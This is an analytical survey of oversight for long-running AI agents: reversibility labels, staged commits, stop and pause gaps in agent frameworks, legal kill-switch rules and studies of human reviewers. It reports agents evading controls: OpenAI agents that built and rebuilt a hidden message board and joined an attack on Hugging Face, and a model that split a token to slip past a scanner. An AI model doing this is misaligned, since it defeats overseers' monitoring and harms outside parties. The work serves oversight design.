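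Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that tracks an agent's earlier steps when deciding which calls to hold for approval. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including some in which an attacker had planted instructions. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. A gate that only checked whether a call reads or writes would have held 18 of these actions for approval. A gate that also tracked whether the agent had already read data, and so had something to leak, would have held all 29. It would have caught the other 11 by treating a request for a web page as a possible leak, because the address itself can carry data out.

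### Finding out the class beforehand

The easiest method is to label each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or in contact with the outside world. The labels are optional, and many developers leave them out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that, of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry, 26.0% had no labels and only 3.1% had one marking an actual destructive operation. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 58.8% of a random sample of 2,766 tools. The two papers sampled servers differently, so the true rate is uncertain.

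Software can't yet reliably find destructive tools in source code. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people reviewed 40 code repositories and identified 319 destructive tools. An automatic extractor had flagged 54 of them.

MCP's labels are also too coarse, since none of them means "compensable". Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their own classes and compared the result with a registry they had drafted with AI help. The two disagreed on 118 tools, and for 61 of these the disagreement determined whether the agent would have to ask permission. The registry isn't a fully reliable reference either. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its entries, again with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the registry's. Tools are hard to classify partly because a tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads,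 but it can call a function that writes.

Labeling a tool by its consequences helps an agent only if the agent sees the label. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) classify sending an e-mail as destructive because people will have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. They trained small models to ask before destructive calls, but found that the models often never saw the labels. Their first models had learned to ask based on the names of particular tools, and asked much less often when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

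A model can instead judge each action as it comes up. Kang and colleagues compared their hand-written rules with a critic model, using six agents on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The rules gave better task results in eight of the 18 combinations of agent and business, including all six for the airline, and the critic gave better results in the other ten. The rules also improved on having no safety check in only eight of the 18. These scores measure how well the agents served customers, so they don't show which method prevented more harm. A model's judgement can also be confidently wrong, as in the Replit case.

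Researchers have also tried to learn reversibility from experience. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, a classifier learns from recorded pairs of states whether a change from one to the other is more likely than the reverse. It learns that breaking a vase is probably irreversible because vases break but do not mend, whereas doors open and close about equally often. *When to Ask for Help* uses a similar classifier to check whether a learning agent has entered a state it cannot leave. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for judging reversibility within a fixed period, which misses changes that take longer to reverse, and for applying one threshold everywhere. It replaces the classifier with an estimate that the agent updates as it learns, and adds a rollback mechanism.

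These methods suit games and simulated robots, where an agent can break things many times without doing real harm. A company can't let an agent repeatedly delete its database to learn whether the deletion can be undone. Past records can also make an action look permanent when people could undo it but usually don't. For example, if nobody has ever restored a particular backup, deleting the original data will look permanent.

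### Holding effects back

Estimates of reversibility are unreliable, so developers may do better to make more actions reversible. They have several ways to do this, most of which predate AI agents.

The simplest way to hold back an action is a draft, which an agent can write and a person or program can send. Soft deletion hides a file or database and removes it only after a waiting period, as Railway's API now does. A shadow copy is a private version of some files or data that the agent can change. The agent sees its changes when it reads the copy, but nobody else does until the overseer accepts them. An outbox holds back actions that affect other systems by storing each message or payment as a request, which a separate program sends later.

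All of these lengthen *C*, the time from decision to commitment (see the first section). This helps only if someone or something checks the work during the extra time. The billing e-mails sit in a queue for five hours, but the company still sends the wrong price because nobody reads them.

Holding actions back can cause problems because circumstances can change between the decision and the release. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) therefore proposes checking an agent's authority when its work is about to take effect. The agent can only submit a proposal, which lists the policies, facts and software versions it relied on. A central service compares this list with the current versions. If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal as stale and the agent redoes the work. Otherwise, the service runs a final check and puts the action in an outbox.

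A change of policy does not withdraw actions already in the outbox, so somebody has to cancel them separately. This is safe enough if the outbox empties within seconds, but in the billing run e-mails wait there for five hours, from 01:00 to 06:00. If a manager abandons the new price at 04:00, a check at 01:00 will already have approved e-mails that nobody wants any more, so the check needs to happen at 06:00, when they are due to be sent.

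### How Cordon works

Chen and colleagues built Cordon, a prototype that combines a shadow copy, an outbox and a check at release. It sits between the harness and the tools and treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction, which in databases means a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.

In the first phase, called "prepare", the agent works normally but its changes do not take effect. Cordon gives every result an identifier and records which later steps use it, so it can trace a Slack message back to the log it came from. It makes file changes in a shadow copy. Messages and other external actions go into the outbox, with a record of the recipient, the content, where the content came from and whether the agent has the authority to send it. Each entry also has an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated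 request.

Next, Cordon validates the transaction as a whole against the user's current intention, the agent's current authority and the system's policies. The rule for committing is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

A transaction *T* may commit only if it passes validation, all its external effects *E* are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo its local writes *W* and deletions *D*. In the outage example, validation would find a path from the secret key to the Slack channel and stop the message. In another of Chen and colleagues' cases, a clean-up command stays inside the folder it is allowed to change but queues more deletions than the policy permits.

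Finally, Cordon commits or aborts. To abort, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the outbox entries, which is quick because nothing outside has changed. To commit, it first writes a manifest of everything it is about to do, then moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved entries from the outbox. If the computer crashes during the commit, Cordon uses the manifest to finish committing, or to roll back if the files no longer match. It does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

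Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each containing a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, stopped 14, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers designed the workflows themselves and used Cordon's own rules to define what counted as a violation. The result shows that Cordon applies its rules reliably and that checks on single steps miss a lot, but it provides little evidence about harms the rules don't describe.

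The $49 price is one of those. The billing agent had authority to set prices and e-mail customers, it leaked nothing, and it used no untrusted data. Cordon could hold the e-mails and charges until the end of the task, which would leave time to compare the price with the instruction, but it would then release them unless somebody had added a rule to make that comparison.

### What holding back costs

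The most obvious drawback of holding actions back is delay. When Chen and colleagues had Cordon request approval in every workflow and approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Judging from their other timings, each approval took only about 12 seconds. If the reviewer is asleep when the billing agent finishes at 02:15, approval will take much longer, and after 06:00 the delay makes the e-mails late. If an agent has worked for hours on information that has since changed, rejecting its work, as Salas proposes, can also waste the whole run. Salas suggests shorter stages and saved intermediate results to limit the loss. Holding back only the calls that need it would limit the delay, and there may be few of them, since Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of calls are irreversible.

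Holding actions back also forces the agent to plan before it has their results. It can see its own edits in a shadow copy, but it cannot learn from an outbox which of 2,000 cards the bank will decline. Agents handle this uncertainty badly. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Li in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Idempotency keys cut repeats from 28% to 4%, evidently in a different set of episodes. Wang and colleagues point out that these keys can fail because an agent composes a new request when it retries, whereas a conventional program sends the same one again. If the wording differs, a key based on the original request may not match.

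If a person has to approve everything in the outbox, the number of requests becomes a problem. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the gate that keeps track of earlier steps would have sent 1,904 approval requests over 1,209 runs without an attack. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs among them would have finished without a request. People who face many similar requests tend to approve them in bulk. In the same study, Sufi gave the first nine ratings individually, then approved AI suggestions for the other 139 in batches. At least one of those suggestions wrongly rated a browser search tool as harmless, although the tool has an option that writes its output to a file. A reviewer of the billing run would face 2,000 e-mails and 2,000 charges, all with the same amount, $49. Comparing one of them with the original instruction would do more good than approving all 4,000.

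Some services have no drafts, no delay and no way to cancel, so an action is committed as soon as the agent calls them. An outbox can still hold the request before it reaches such a service, provided that the agent has no other route. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, found its own way to GitHub. The program that empties the outbox therefore has to hold the only credentials. Salas tested what happens when some programs keep their own passwords to an outside service. Eight actions bypassed the central check, and a comparison of records found all eight, but only after they had taken effect. Cordon refuses tools whose effects it cannot observe, or else lets them run and records that they were outside its control.

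## What does stopping an agent stop?

Holding actions back gives an overseer time to step in, most obviously by pressing Stop. That sends a command to one program, usually the harness. By then, parts of the agent's work may be running on the model's server, in separate processes or at other companies, so the overseer needs to know which of them the command will reach.

### Text and tool calls

Stopping an agent first halts the text the model is generating. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law handles stopping, Perez (2026) points out that ordinary measures such as closing an account keep the harness from acting on that text, whatever the model writes.

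Even so, text can keep arriving briefly after a stop. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) aborted 18 requests to a model, but the receiving programs still got 170 tokens (short pieces of text) that had been waiting in queues. That averages about nine per request, which could be enough to complete a short tool call.

Some harnesses also start a tool before the model has finished its reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of 30 design decisions, accepts this only for read-only tools. If a harness discards a reply partway, a command from that reply can keep running under an identifier the model never received. Joshi's own harness passed the basic test of starting no new tool call or model request after a stop, but failed the wider checklist item on stopping.

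Calls that have already gone out are harder to stop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six software frameworks for building agents. Each had at least one set-up in which it reported a run as cancelled and a tool's effect happened afterwards. The outcome depended on details that an overseer would rarely know. In Python, a tool written to hand back control at intervals stopped cleanly, but the same tool on a separate thread ran to the end. In JavaScript, even tools that handed back control kept running.

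Time limits had similar problems. One framework, CrewAI, reported that a tool had exceeded its limit only after the tool had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoids this by rejecting time limits on tools it cannot interrupt, so developers at least learn of the problem before they run the agent.

### A pause can cover only part of the work

Many agents pause for approval before a sensitive action. Khan found that this pause often does not stop the whole agent. A model can issue several tool calls at once, and the framework may suspend only the one that needs approval. The others run while the person is deciding, so if one of them is harmful, a rejection comes too late to prevent it.

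To find out when this happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, a widely used framework. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did. The same problem appeared in every framework tested that asks for approval before an action. A faster reviewer would not help, because the other actions finish before the framework can accept an answer.

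How often this matters depends on the task. Khan tested four models, all older than today's best, on three tasks chosen to provoke the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went ahead despite the pause. On an independent customer-service benchmark, the models tested mostly made one change at a time. But when a job had two independent steps with real consequences, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. The billing agent would be at risk if it queued the e-mails and charged the cards in a single step, with approval required only for the charges.

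Resuming an agent can also cause harm. After a pause, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so anything the agent did earlier in that step happens twice. Three of the other frameworks record finished work and did not repeat it.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that holds every action until someone has decided on it. With SoundGate, no action escaped in the same 1,200 runs, and each change took about a millisecond longer. Like an outbox, SoundGate works only if the agent has no other way to act on the outside world.

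### Background processes and sub-agents

Agents also start programs that run in the background, such as a long test or a data import. In tests of coding agents, Li, Huang and colleagues (*Ring-0 by Default*, 2026) found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around the process rather than the process itself. When it does, stopping the task reports success but leaves the process running. To be sure the process has stopped, an overseer should check the operating system's list of processes.

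Sub-agents may run on different machines and under different software. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) used the documentation and released code of seven frameworks and protocols to compare what each lets an operator stop. The table below includes A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks.

| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
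| A2A | One task at a time | The task, because cancellation may fail |
| MCP | A request or a task | The work, because the receiver may ignore the cancellation |
| LangGraph | One run or many | A tool call that has already started |
| AutoGen | A run, or the whole system | Some tools, and the message being processed |
| CrewAI | Nothing directly; there are only time and step limits | Everything, until a limit is reached |
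| OpenAI Agents SDK | A run, at once or after the current turn | Tools that cannot be interrupted |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of agents, or the whole system | Agents that have already received a message |

None of these controls identifies the agents that have already used a faulty result. Zhan and colleagues simulated a fault in a smart-home service, where a planning agent produced a schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant read the schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. It had sent seven by the time an alert identified the schedule as faulty. Blocking the schedule then prevented none of the remaining 13 wrong commands, because the assistant had already read it. Shutting down the assistant's whole team prevented all 13, but users got no answers. Blocking every device command also prevented them, but it disabled an unrelated agent that controlled other devices.

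Zhan and colleagues' system, Airlock, records which agent has read what. It blocked all 13 lamp commands and let the unrelated agent continue. Across their tests, when the alert came, the agents had issued only one of the 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented, so clearing the queues would have stopped almost none of them. But Airlock depends on up-to-date records. In a stress test with 63 agents, the records typically took about 27 to 91 seconds to reach the central program, and only one of 22 runs had no harmful actions after the alert.

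Cancelling a sub-agent can also confuse the agents waiting for it. According to the orchestrating agent's instructions in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), cancelling a subtask kills its process but leaves the subtask in the plan, with a cancellation notice as its result. Later subtasks may then go ahead unless the orchestrator changes them too. Suppose the billing job used one sub-agent for accounts and another for e-mails. If an overseer cancelled only the first at 23:00, the second might still tell all 2,000 customers about a price that most did not yet have.

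### What outlasts the run

Scheduled jobs are run by a scheduler, which keeps running after the agent has stopped. If someone halts the billing agent at 01:30, the mail server still sends the e-mails at 06:00. The overseer has to find and cancel each job separately. Some schedules start new agents rather than single actions, so the work can begin again with nobody present.

Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, also stay valid until someone revokes them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running security tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to Zhan and colleagues, the agents used shared credentials to build a message board in a software repository. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and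 about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI identified the source four days later.

Revoking a credential stops every program that depends on it, including any needed for repairs. If the company revoked the billing agent's access at 23:10, the agent could not restore the 417 accounts it had changed, and someone else would need access and the saved copy to restore them. Revocation may also come too late to stop requests that another company has already accepted. The payment company could keep settling charges submitted at 02:00 even if the agent lost its access at 02:05.

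Stopping an agent doesn't retract the messages it has delivered either. Another agent that has received an instruction can still act on it, so the overseer has to contact whoever might act next.

### Replacing a run instead of ending it

An overseer often wants the agent to change course and continue. At 23:00, for example, someone might correct the price and tell the billing agent to carry on from there. The model's server then has to drop the old work and start the new work, ideally without recomputing what the two share.

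Zhang and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, built a system called RETIRE to manage this switch. It extends vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. While a model reads text, the server stores intermediate results in memory so that it need not process the same text again. RETIRE gives each attempt at a task a version number and separates two things that servers usually treat together: the memory an attempt occupies, and its authority to publish output. The switch has five stages:

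1. **Advance.** The server makes the new version current. From then on it rejects output from the old version, including text already waiting in a queue.
2. **Fence.** The server starts no more work for the old version and lets work under way continue only to the next point where it can safely end. It also makes sure that the old version can no longer change the stored results.
3. **Align.** The server compares the old and new text to find the longest beginning they share. It then certifies the stored results for that part, if they are complete and the settings match.
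4. **Resume.** The new version takes over the certified results and processes only the text that differs.
5. **Reclaim.** The server frees the remaining memory later, while the new version is already running.

Zhang and colleagues describe the time saved with two sums. If a server aborts a request and starts again from nothing, the delay is

*T*(abort) = *T*(tail) + *T*(full),

where *T*(tail) is the wait for the old work to end and *T*(full) is the time to process the whole new text. With RETIRE it becomes

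*T*(versioned) = *T*(safe) + *T*(align) + *T*(suffix),

the time to reach a safe point, certify the shared part and process the rest.

In the main test, RETIRE cut the typical wait for the first token of the new reply from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds, with a median reduction of 17.1%. Quickly revoking the old work reduced the wait by 5.6% by itself, and reusing the stored results reduced it by 10.3%. RETIRE offers little when an ordinary server still has the shared results in memory, and was up to 2% slower in that case. When nobody interrupted, it slowed text generation by about 1%.

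The benefit was much larger when interruptions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of a coding agent's records, which included 24 interruptions. They kept the original timing but used artificial prompts. With ordinary aborts, up to 22 abandoned attempts were running at once. The server delivered 40,499 tokens of obsolete text, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, the server delivered no obsolete text and all nine made progress. Repeated corrections can therefore overload an ordinary server so much that the latest correction never takes effect.

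RETIRE governs only the server, and Zhang and colleagues leave external actions to the agent's runtime, here the harness. RETIRE can suppress a tool call that the model has written but the server has not yet delivered, but it cannot undo one that the harness has carried out, so the 250 accounts changed by 23:00 would keep the wrong price. The certificate also shows only that the stored computation is sound, not that the text is correct. If the revised context still contains the agent's earlier call with $49 in it, the new version inherits that call.

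### Six ways to intervene

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, offers more choices than stopping or continuing. In this design, a central component compares each proposed action with what the agent may do and what it has done so far. Its decision then takes effect through the company's existing controls over networks, identities, devices and data. Those four sets of controls and the central component are the five planes. The component can intervene at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the final record, and has six interventions available besides allowing or refusing an action. The billing run could use all of them:

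| Intervention | What it changes | In the billing run |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Whether the agent continues for now | Suspend the run at 22:40, before the price reaches any account |
| Modify | The details of an action | Replace $49 with $39 in the call that writes the price table |
| Narrow | What the agent may do | Withdraw permission to charge cards but keep permission to restore accounts |
| Escalate | Who decides | Ask the finance manager which price is right |
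| Defer | When an action may happen | Hold the e-mails until someone has checked the price |
| Roll back | An effect that has already happened | Restore the accounts from the saved copy |

The six remedies suit different moments. Modifying a call takes the least effort, but it works only before the harness carries the call out. Narrowing permissions is often better than a complete stop, because the agent can still repair its work. Deferring an action suits an overseer who suspects a problem but can't yet confirm it. Rolling back works only if the action can be reversed or compensated for.

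Tallam's evidence for the design is limited. The decision-making component took only a few microseconds per decision and passed tests of its internal rules, but the complete system has not yet been benchmarked with working agents. Its controls also govern only actions that pass through them. If a pause in this design relied on a framework that suspends one branch at a time, it would have the gap that Khan found.

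### When finishing is safer

If a program stops in the middle of a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. This only partly solves the problem of interruption, because an agent's work usually spans many transactions. Suppose an agent has to split a column of customers' names into first names and surnames. It adds two empty columns, copies the names across, switches the website to the new columns and then deletes the old one.

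Stopping the agent after the first step is harmless, since nothing uses the empty columns. But if the agent switches the website to the new columns before it has finished copying, stopping it then leaves some customers without a name, and letting it finish would be better. Stopping after the copying but before the switch is safe for a while, but the copy gradually goes out of date because the website still writes new customers to the old column.

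At a safe stopping point, nothing harmful is left half done, including pending effects, and the state stays harmless until somebody returns to it. In the billing run, stopping at 22:40 is safe as long as no other program reads the new price table. Stopping at 00:50 is also safe, because every account has the same plan and no e-mail is waiting, so the company can sort out the price in the morning. By 01:30 the queued e-mails make stopping unsafe again.

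If the overseer notices a problem between two such points, the choice depends on how likely the problem is to be real. Let *p* be that probability. Let *L* be the extra damage if the problem is real and the agent carries on to the next safe stopping point, and let *S* be the cost of halting now for a false alarm. An immediate halt is better if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

Suppose that halting for a false alarm at 23:00 would cost $500 in staff time, because customers would be on two different plans overnight. An immediate halt takes effect at 23:10, after 417 accounts have changed. If the overseer waits until 00:50, all 2,000 will have changed. If the saved copy is sound, waiting adds 1,583 accounts to restore, which takes an extra hour and 35 minutes. If that extra work costs $100, the overseer should halt at once only if the problem is more than 83% likely to be real. But if the copy is missing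 the discounts and each overwritten account loses a $20 discount, *L* is almost $32,000 and the threshold falls to about 1.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that the condition of the backup can matter more than the strength of the alarm.

Other industries face the same problem. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can release the very substances operators are trying to contain, so they shut down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects others, so staff have to coordinate the stop across the network. Perez argues that agents add to these difficulties because different companies control the model, the tools and the accounts, and the agent itself may resist.

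### What Anthropic tells its models about pausing

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should comply if Anthropic genuinely asks it to pause or stop. Claude may express disagreement but should not ignore the request or work against it. They reason that this "null action" is rarely harmful and that the ability to invoke it is an important safety mechanism.

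Elsewhere they seem less sure that doing nothing is harmless. They say Claude should raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop partway through, because leaving a task incomplete can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

The passages are compatible because they concern different decisions. The surgeon comparison applies when Claude itself has doubts and is considering abandoning a task. The "null action" passage applies when Anthropic orders a stop, and there the constitution gives human control priority over Claude's judgement of the consequences. This is reasonable, since an agent that could refuse to stop whenever it judged the moment unsuitable would be hard to control. But the person giving the order then has to choose the moment well, and may know less than the agent about what is half done. An agent could comply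 and still help by listing its unfinished steps and pending effects as it stops.

The claim that stopping is rarely harmful is also more convincing for a chatbot than for an agent halfway through a billing run of 2,000 accounts. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that long, multistep tasks raise particular problems and say that Anthropic will probably give more detailed guidance. The passage on pausing mentions only Anthropic, but in the billing run the order would come from the company using the model. Under a more general rule that covers this case, Claude should not undermine the ability of people with legitimate authority to shut it down, as far as their role allows.

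A stop command needs some check on who sent it, because an agent that obeys every request to stop lets outsiders easily interrupt its work. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

### Two legal standards

European law contains two different ideas of what a stop should achieve. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state". The high-risk category includes systems used for recruitment and credit scoring, but probably not the billing agent.

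That is the right aim for a long-running agent, but the Act doesn't define a safe state. Perez notes that it also doesn't settle who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may start again. The company that provides the system has to build in a way to stop it, and the organisation that uses it has to arrange the oversight. Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

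In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. An inspector can test the kill function by placing some orders, using it and checking whether any orders remain.

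But cancelling every unexecuted order does not guarantee a safe state. Suppose a firm has bought shares on one exchange and has an order waiting to sell the same number on another. If it cancels the sell order, it still owns the shares and will lose money if their price falls. The regulation specifies what the firm must cancel and leaves it to deal with the trades already made.

For the billing run, a rule like the trading one would require the company to be able to cancel every unsent e-mail and unsettled payment at once, and to know which agent had created them. Cancelling them at 05:30 would stop the e-mails and the overcharges, but all 2,000 accounts would still show $49. A safe-state rule would also cover the accounts, if someone had decided beforehand what state they should be in.

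## What happens when a person steps in during a run?

Most people who interrupt an agent want to correct it or give it information it lacks, then let it carry on. This works only if the person notices the problem in time and the agent applies the change while still following the rest of its instructions.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the running times in the first section, also looked at how people supervise agents. It used records from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, but only for one product, which people use mostly for programming. The API sample covers thousands of customers' agents, but the researchers could not tell which calls belonged to the same run. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

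By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

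Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people taking a while to change a default setting. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

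Approving every action is not necessarily the more careful method. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a higher interruption rate is only weak evidence of good oversight, because it doesn't measure whether people stepped in before a commitment point or whether the 91% of turns without an interruption needed one.

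People also seem to be less involved in more complex tasks. In the API sample, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because the staff figures count interventions per session instead of per turn and follow one company over time, as the models and the product improved.

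### What people interrupt for

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. People most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, people had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves, such as deploying the code (7%), or changed their requirements partway through (5%).

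The published list of reasons for interruptions has no separate entry for stopping a harmful effect that is already on its way. Such cases may be counted as corrections, or they may be among the roughly one-third of interruptions that the list doesn't cover. Either way, most of what is known about interruptions concerns people steering work as they watch it, which is quite different from responding to an alarm at 05:20 about e-mails due to go out at 06:00, as an engineer might have to.

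Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. A question before the agent acts is more useful than an interruption afterwards, because the overseer still has all of *C* available. But an agent can only ask about what it finds uncertain. The billing agent entered $49 without any sign of doubt, so it would probably not have asked.

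### Why a rate per call understates the risk

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible may sound reassuring, but an overseer is responsible for whole runs. If every call carried that chance independently, the probability that a run of *n* calls contained at least one irreversible action would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ.

That is about 8% for ten calls, 55% for 100 and 91% for 300. Real runs won't follow the formula closely, because irreversible calls cluster. A coding agent may make none in a day, while an agent that answers customers' e-mails makes one with every reply. The sample also gives more weight to tasks with many calls, such as repeated file edits, which probably lowers the average.

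More importantly, scoring calls separately hides how they combine. The billing run makes 10,001 calls if the agent handles each customer separately. A classifier that counts an e-mail to a customer as irreversible would flag the 2,000 e-mails, which are 20% of the total. It would mark the call that wrote the price table as reversible, which was true at 22:30. But that call then determined the contents of all 2,000 e-mails and the amounts of all 2,000 charges.

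Agents can also spread an unwanted action over several steps. OpenAI reports that its long-running internal model did this while trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, which is text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner did not detect it. The model wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner. A person reading the whole sequence would have understood this at once, but the scanner missed it because it checked each action separately.

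### Longer tasks, less watching

People have since given agents longer tasks. OpenAI reports that more than 70% of people who used its coding agent, Codex, in May 2026 asked it to do at least one task that would take a person over an hour.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how the company's research staff use agents. These are specialists using their own company's tools, yet over the previous six months they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The hours are estimates of how long the work would take a person, as in METR's measure, and the figures include only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. Many of these tasks might have succeeded without help.

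They also have more and more agents to watch. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Even if all the staff did nothing but watch one agent at a time, about two-thirds of the agents' work would go unwatched. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

It also matters who steps in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message set off around ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The wrong price would fall into the second group, since a person chose $39 and the agent mistyped it.

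When a session ran into trouble, users whom Claude rated as experts in the subject reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without having produced any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic takes this as a sign that knowing the subject helps people steer the agent. Some of the gap may come from the method. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so users whose corrections worked would tend to look like experts. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use and in which a late effect is most likely to go unnoticed.

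### What reviewers miss

Even a person looking at the right run may not see what is wrong with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

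In the first study, participants set the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

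Participants found the log long and repetitive, and hard to pick up again after looking away. Some relied on it when they should have checked the result. During a pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket while the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log. Others had doubts but did not act on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

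The second study tried three shorter displays on tasks that the agent had already finished. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written summary with links to the evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick against each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes a task with the specification and six and a half with the others. Each display had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

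People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This probably explains why the flowchart did poorly, since a flowchart shows a sensible order of steps but not how the agent carried out each one.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached a specification to the full record, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant step. Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Worryingly, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the original. With so few people, the effect on speed could be zero, and the data only just rule out zero effect on confidence.

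The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but followed the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. A software-generated summary of the record could easily have the same fault. In the billing run, it might put a tick beside "apply the new price", which would make the mistake harder to see. A line reading "monthly price: $49" would let the reviewer check the price against the instruction. It therefore seems better for a display to show the values the agent used than to report that it succeeded.

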